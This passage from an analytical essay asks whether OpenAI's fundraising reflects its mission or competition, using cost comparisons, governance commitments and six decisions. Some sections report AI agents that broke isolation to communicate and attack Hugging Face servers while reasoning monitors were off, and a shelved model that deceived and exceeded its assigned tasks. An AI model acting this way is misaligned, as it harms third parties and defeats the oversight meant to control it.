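OpenAI's costs were only about a third higher than Anthropic's, but its loss was $12.9 billion larger. Anthropic's higher revenue accounts for $7.0 billion (54%) of that gap. Anthropic's costs include a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, revenue accounts for 47% of the gap and Anthropic's lower costs account for the rest.

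Anthropic's history points more strongly to sales. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million. It became profitable even though its quarterly compute bill grew from about $0.9 billion to $5.5 billion, because its revenue grew about thirty-fold.

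In July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI and chip industries, described Anthropic as the leader in sales to businesses and OpenAI as "unfocused and money-burning". The firm expected Anthropic to make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic made a loss. Without the donation charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The figures for 2025 are better evidence that a lab can stay at the frontier while spending less. Anthropic's operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, 37% of OpenAI's $34 billion. It spent a total of $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, less than two-fifths of what OpenAI spent on research and development. Yet Anthropic was the leading developer in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a study of 30 frontier model releases.

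Part of the gap could come from the companies' different missions. OpenAI says it wants to put AI in everyone's hands, and it serves hundreds of millions of people who don't pay, while Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from businesses. But free users cost OpenAI about $4 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of the $21 billion by which its total costs exceeded Anthropic's.

Anthropic may also have been unable to keep its spending low. By the third quarter of 2026 its operating costs had reached an annual rate of $70 billion, more than five times their level in 2025, and it was paying high prices for compute at short notice. Its revenue growth still slowed that quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because its models had become less useful relative to those of OpenAI and others. On this evidence, a frontier lab could manage on much less than OpenAI's budget for a year or so, but had to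 spend more to catch up once it had the customers.

### What Anthropic's purpose seems to change

Anthropic's refusal to sell advertising shows its purpose more clearly than its spending does. Rijo found no plan for advertising in Anthropic's prospectus, while OpenAI expects $100 billion from advertising in 2030. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has a stronger mission than OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has little use for advertising.

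Anthropic's dispute with the American government is stronger evidence. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic accepted the loss of a large customer and warned investors that it could lose others because of the dispute. But the refusal may also have helped it attract researchers and some customers.

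Anthropic also told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It then raised a record sum from them and signed contracts for more compute. If Anthropic is sincere, a lab can give up sales for its principles and still let competition determine its budget. The same could be true of OpenAI.

### Organisations that raise far less

Sutskever, who estimated in 2017 that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company's only aim is to build a safe superintelligence, and at its founding it planned to sell nothing until it had built one. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion.

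OpenAI spent that much on research and development in less than two months of 2025. Sutskever has argued that the gap in research is smaller than the gap in funding, because larger labs use much of their compute to serve customers and also pay for sales staff and product features. He is right that the research gap is smaller, but OpenAI's research spending alone was still more than six times what Safe Superintelligence had raised.

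If Safe Superintelligence succeeded on a budget of about $3 billion, it would refute the claim that OpenAI's mission requires more. Having raised that amount doesn't show that it is enough. The company would also have to spread the benefits to everyone after building the system, and OpenAI is already paying for part of that work.

The Allen Institute for AI is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It publishes its language models with their data and code so that other researchers can study and rebuild them. In August 2025, Nvidia and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, promised $152 million over five years for this work. OpenAI's costs in 2025 averaged $152 million every 39 hours.

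The institute comes closer than OpenAI does to OpenAI's first mission statement, which promised to share plans openly as part of a larger community. But it doesn't build frontier models, and OpenAI's Charter treats being at the frontier as a condition for having influence. Anyone who rejects that condition can cite the institute as a way to serve the public for a tiny fraction of the cost, while those who accept it will think the institute's work is useful but can't affect how the first AGI turns out.

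Chinese developers are a harder case for OpenAI because their best models are only months behind the frontier. DeepSeek, which belongs to the owners of a hedge fund, also says its goal is AGI. It said the final training run for its December 2024 model, V3, cost about $5.6 million. The model's full cost was far higher, because that figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research. Two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, each raised less than $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

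These companies can spend less partly because the leaders have already found out which ideas work. If the leaders stopped, these companies would have to run more experiments themselves. Their budgets therefore reflect the cost of staying a few months behind the leaders, which could be much less than the cost of reaching AGI first.

Developers that let anyone download their models can spread them cheaply, because the people who use a model pay for the computers that run it. OpenAI pays for the computers itself and has to recover the money from subscribers, advertisers or investors. Open release therefore provides some of the wide access that Altman gives as a reason for buying compute, and needs much less capital. But the developer can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

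These developers meet the requirements of OpenAI's mission only if being a close second is good enough. In that case, a lab six months behind can bring people nearly the same benefits six months later, and most of OpenAI's extra spending pays for its lead.

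## What OpenAI does when its mission and its competitive interest conflict

Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. Such a mission can affect what a company does if its leaders believe in it or if someone else has the power to enforce it. Outsiders can't observe what OpenAI's leaders believe, but they can read its legal duties and look at what it did when its mission and competitive interest seemed to conflict.

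### The duties OpenAI accepted in 2025

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business directly, and the mission formally came before profit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, negotiated changes to the plan and in October 2025 agreed not to object. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain, the campaign against the original plan.

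OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out most of these duties. It gives the Foundation power over the Group's directors and requires those directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the Group develops and releases models, and has a contractual right to approve the Group's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend the Group's board meetings.

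The Foundation's control has limits. Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can also remove the Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's warrant for extra shares pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. This could lead the Foundation to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. The restructuring also ended OpenAI's commitment to let the nonprofit govern AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialise it.

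These duties leave OpenAI free to decide how much money to raise and spend. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its stated mission, selling the company and, with some exceptions, creating new shares with a vote on who sits on its board. The list does not include the size or price of an ordinary funding round, or how much compute the Group buys. The Foundation could appoint Group directors who favoured a smaller budget, but most of the Foundation's own directors already sit on the Group's board.

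Spending can also affect safety. If OpenAI commits to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, it has to keep selling new models to pay for it, which makes delaying a release more expensive. A director could reasonably call such a commitment a safety issue and judge it by the mission alone. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the rule would allow this.

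### How well the duties have worked

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain used public information to judge whether OpenAI was keeping each of its 20 commitments.

| Judgement | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and its committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The Group gets the Foundation's approval for the six kinds of action |
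| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and the Group gives the Foundation enough staff and resources |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The Group publishes an annual report on its progress towards the mission |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that there was no public sign of a violation, so the campaign could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. OpenAI has since met one that was not yet due by appointing a second director who serves only the Foundation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined its board on 9 September. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment last-minute, although it came about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

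The best evidence that the safety committee has real power comes from Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested two delays of model releases and had caused others by asking for more data, and that nobody at the company had resisted. That could mean OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. OpenAI has not published which models it delayed, or for how long.

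A security incident in the summer of 2026 is the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to keep isolated, but they found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI resumed its tests of the models' hacking abilities. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

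Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and asks whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. Resuming the tests after three days looks hasty, which fits the competitive explanation. But the staff may not have understood what was happening, and carelessness is weak evidence of a company's aims. In August, OpenAI slowed its training and paused some tests because its next model, Astra, was approaching a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

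OpenAI's own view of the structure is much more favourable. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, calls it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues that the mission and commercial success advance together because the Foundation has more to give away when the company is worth more. A month earlier, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, wrote that the restructuring would let OpenAI "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". This is the mission explanation in its simplest form, but the statement doesn't specify how much capital the mission requires.

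Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the Group "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as an overseer. The remark is weaker evidence of that than it sounds, because the question was about staff rather than oversight.

### Choosing which decisions to examine

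The table lists six decisions in which OpenAI's mission and its competitive interest seemed to call for different actions, and for which both OpenAI's action and its stated reasons are public. The decisions were chosen without regard to which of the two OpenAI followed, because selective examples could support either explanation.

| Decision | What OpenAI would do if the mission came first | What OpenAI would do if competition came first |
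|---|---|---|
| How to divide compute after a promise to safety researchers in 2023 | Give them the promised share even when chips are scarce | Give chips to products and new models first |
| How to respond to Google's Gemini 3 in December 2025 | Continue long-term work unless it might fall behind the frontier | Move staff to the product that is losing ground |
| Whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 | Hold back an unsafe model | Release it unless its flaws would hurt sales |
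| When to list its shares | Wait if a listing would add pressure to hurry | List when that would raise the most money or hurt rivals |
| How to treat researchers accused of sharing information in 2026 | Tolerate sharing that helps safety, unless it creates other dangers | Punish sharing that could help rivals or embarrass the company |
| How fast the Foundation gives money away | Spend quickly if AGI is near | Hold its shares while the company raises money |

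The rule can't correct for decisions that remain secret. OpenAI has reason to publicise its sacrifices, and its critics have reason to publicise its broken promises. Outsiders know about the safety committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify.

### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. It explained that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that nobody yet knew how to control it.

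Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Altman replied to Leike, saying that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", and the company said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Superalignment was the first of four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years.

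The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though people often remember it as a fifth of all the company's compute. Each funding round therefore made it a smaller share of OpenAI's budget. If the compute secured by then was worth $5 billion, a figure invented for illustration, the team's share would have been $1 billion, or $250 million a year over four years. That is about 5% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and 0.5% of the roughly $50 billion it committed to compute for 2026.

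OpenAI could still have kept its promise in another way, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and other teams also do safety research. It may have spent more than it promised, but it has not published the figures that would prove it. Leike had just resigned in protest, so he was not a neutral witness, though Fortune's sources supported his complaint about compute.

This decision is the strongest evidence of the six against the mission explanation, because it concerns how OpenAI uses the compute it raises money to buy. If OpenAI needed compute mainly to make AGI safe and beneficial, the team responsible for controlling superintelligence should have been one of the last to run short of it. However, this happened in 2023 and 2024, when chips were scarce and OpenAI's budget was much smaller.

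### The "code red"

Altman declared the "code red" in early December 2025, the month after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI postponed advertising and its shopping and health agents to concentrate on ChatGPT, and it released a new model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks. Google, an ordinary company with a business to defend, had reportedly reacted in much the same way three years earlier, declaring its own "code red" when ChatGPT appeared.

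Gemini 3 did not make AGI more expensive to build, so a mission with a fixed cost can't explain OpenAI's reaction to it. The mission explains the reaction better if it requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier, because OpenAI then had to respond if it was falling behind. But Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, which does more to keep users than to give OpenAI influence over AGI.

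Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to make ChatGPT more capable and expand access to it around the world. That fits Altman's later description of the mission as universal prosperity, although any company that wanted more customers could give the same reason. The competitive reading is simpler because it also explains the timing. Gemini 3 came out between October and December, while people's need for access to AI stayed the same.

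The "code red" may also have affected how much money OpenAI needed. OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn to 2030 more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026. Gemini 3 came out in between, but demand and the price of compute had also risen, so the timing is only weak evidence that competition raised the forecast.

### The shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without asking for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both internally and when it released a model to users.

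OpenAI gave up a valuable model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Agents that can do such tasks are central to OpenAI's plans for business customers. OpenAI was also seeking new investment that week, when an impressive new model would have been particularly useful.

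The cost was limited, though. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other new models the week before, so its customers already had recent models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's revenue in September was about $4.2 billion. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised monthly revenue by a hypothetical 5%, each month without it cost OpenAI about $210 million, or less than 2% of its operating loss for the quarter.

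A company with no mission might have made the same decision. Businesses won't trust an agent with their email and accounts if it deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so these faults made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The Hugging Face attack was also recent, and the *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general was investigating it. Another incident could have cost OpenAI much more than it would have earned from an extra month of sales.

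The decision would be stronger evidence for the mission if the model had mainly endangered people who were not OpenAI's customers. A model that could help users build weapons, for instance, might sell well until someone used it to build one. Deception is a mixed case because it worries both customers and safety researchers. Still, the decision is evidence against the idea that OpenAI will release any model that helps it keep up with its rivals.

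### The delayed listing

Altman told Fortune on 12 September 2026 that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." His explanation was that OpenAI first had to adjust to more capable AI, and the Hugging Face attack made this somewhat more credible. Two weeks later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been harder for a newly listed company because it would have had to explain the delay to investors who could sell their shares the same day.

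Valuation is another possible reason to wait. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had proposed a private round valuing OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. If OpenAI raised $80 billion by listing, new shareholders would get 6.3% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.2 trillion, compared with 5.1% at $1.5 trillion. The difference is worth more than $15 billion to existing shareholders, which would give them good reason to wait for a higher price even if they never thought about safety.

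But price alone doesn't explain OpenAI's behaviour very well, since in November it sold $11 billion of shares privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, much closer to the investors' figure than to its own. It may have accepted a low price for a small sale while hoping for a better one in a large listing. A private round also let it raise money without publishing a prospectus, from which rivals could have learned about its finances and contracts. Dina reports that one person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters and pay for more acquisitions.

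The delay hurt OpenAI's ability to compete for capital because it let Anthropic list first. It also postponed one of the two events that would release Amazon's conditional $35 billion. A company that cared only about raising more than its rivals would have had good reason not to delay, unless it expected a listing to go badly.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive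 information*, 2026).

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a letter in which the researchers gave their own account to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

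Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests". OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what information they had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to make AI safer, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule because it protected secrets that rivals wanted. Keeping some secrets also helps safety, since a description of how a model escapes its test environment could help an attacker. Outsiders who don't know what the documents contained can't tell whether the dismissals protected the public, OpenAI's lead or its reputation.

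The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would start assessing its models and safeguards from inside. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the researchers simply to keep METR out. It doesn't settle whether the dismissals were fair, or resolve the researchers' concern that the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly. The episode provides almost no evidence about why OpenAI needs so much capital.

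### The Foundation's stake and its giving

The Foundation has become one of the richest charities in the world, at least on paper. Its stake in OpenAI had risen from about $130 billion to close to $200 billion by September 2026, but its grants have been much smaller.

| | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks | $25 billion | No deadline announced |
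| Planned spending across all programmes | At least $1 billion | The year from March 2026 |
| First grants from the People-First AI Fund, to 208 community groups | $40.5 million | December 2025 |
| Remaining grants from the fund's first $50 million | $9.5 million | After December 2025 |
| Further commitment to the fund | $50 million | 2026 |

Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment had no time frame. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* describes the $1 billion plan, which includes early spending towards that commitment. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion. The figures for the fund come from the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

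The new plans are still far larger than anything the nonprofit did before. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its operations into the new subsidiary, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and a new charity can waste money if it spends faster than it can judge applications.

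Critics still find the pace too slow. Don Howard, who heads another large California foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount". The Not For Private Gain campaign notes that a private foundation would have to spend 5% of its assets a year, which would be about $10 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The planned $1 billion is only 0.5%. The campaign also points out that Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which would leave the Foundation little time to prepare society for it.

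Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it would probably have to sell some to give away $10 billion a year. The buyers might be the same investors OpenAI hopes will buy its new shares, and a large sale could also lower the share price. OpenAI's need for capital therefore gives the Foundation a reason to wait, even though its grants are supposed to serve the mission. No public evidence shows that this has influenced the Foundation, and its late start in hiring could by itself explain the pace of its grants.

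The Foundation's grants can't explain OpenAI's need for investment. Investors buy new shares in the Group, which spends the money on compute, staff and other costs. The Foundation's money comes from its stake in the Group. Even if investors had paid for the $1 billion in grants that the Foundation planned, the grants would have used less than 1% of the $122 billion investors committed in March.

### Why a safety decision can't reveal the reason for raising money

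OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of a limit on how it competes, but it doesn't show why the company raised its capital. OpenAI could have raised it either to compete within that limit or to carry out its mission. Similarly, a haulage company might order its drivers to obey the speed limit even when a competitor's drivers don't, and lose some deliveries as a result. That order wouldn't show that the company borrowed money for its lorries to promote road safety.

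Some invented probabilities make the point more exact. Imagine a person considering three possibilities: the mission determines OpenAI's need for money, competition does but OpenAI accepts safety limits, or competition does and OpenAI accepts none. The second column gives the person's initial confidence in each possibility, and the third gives the chance that OpenAI would shelve the model if that possibility were true. The last column is calculated from these using Bayes' theorem.

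| What determines the need for money | Confidence before | Chance of shelving the model | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission | 40% | 80% | 54% |
| Competition within safety limits | 30% | 80% | 41% |
| Competition without limits | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The decision makes competition without limits a very unlikely explanation. The mission becomes a more likely explanation, but only because one of its two alternatives has been nearly ruled out. The odds between the mission and competition within safety limits remain four to three, and more decisions of the same kind would not change them.

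OpenAI's agreement with California makes its safety decisions even less informative about its fundraising. The agreement allows OpenAI's directors to follow the mission strictly when they judge a model's safety but give competition great weight when they decide how much money to raise.

A change in OpenAI's budget would be better evidence. If OpenAI slowed its research for safety reasons and then asked investors for less, its need for money would depend at least partly on the mission. It slowed its training in August 2026, but it sought a large new round the next month and lowered its target only after investors cut their commitments.
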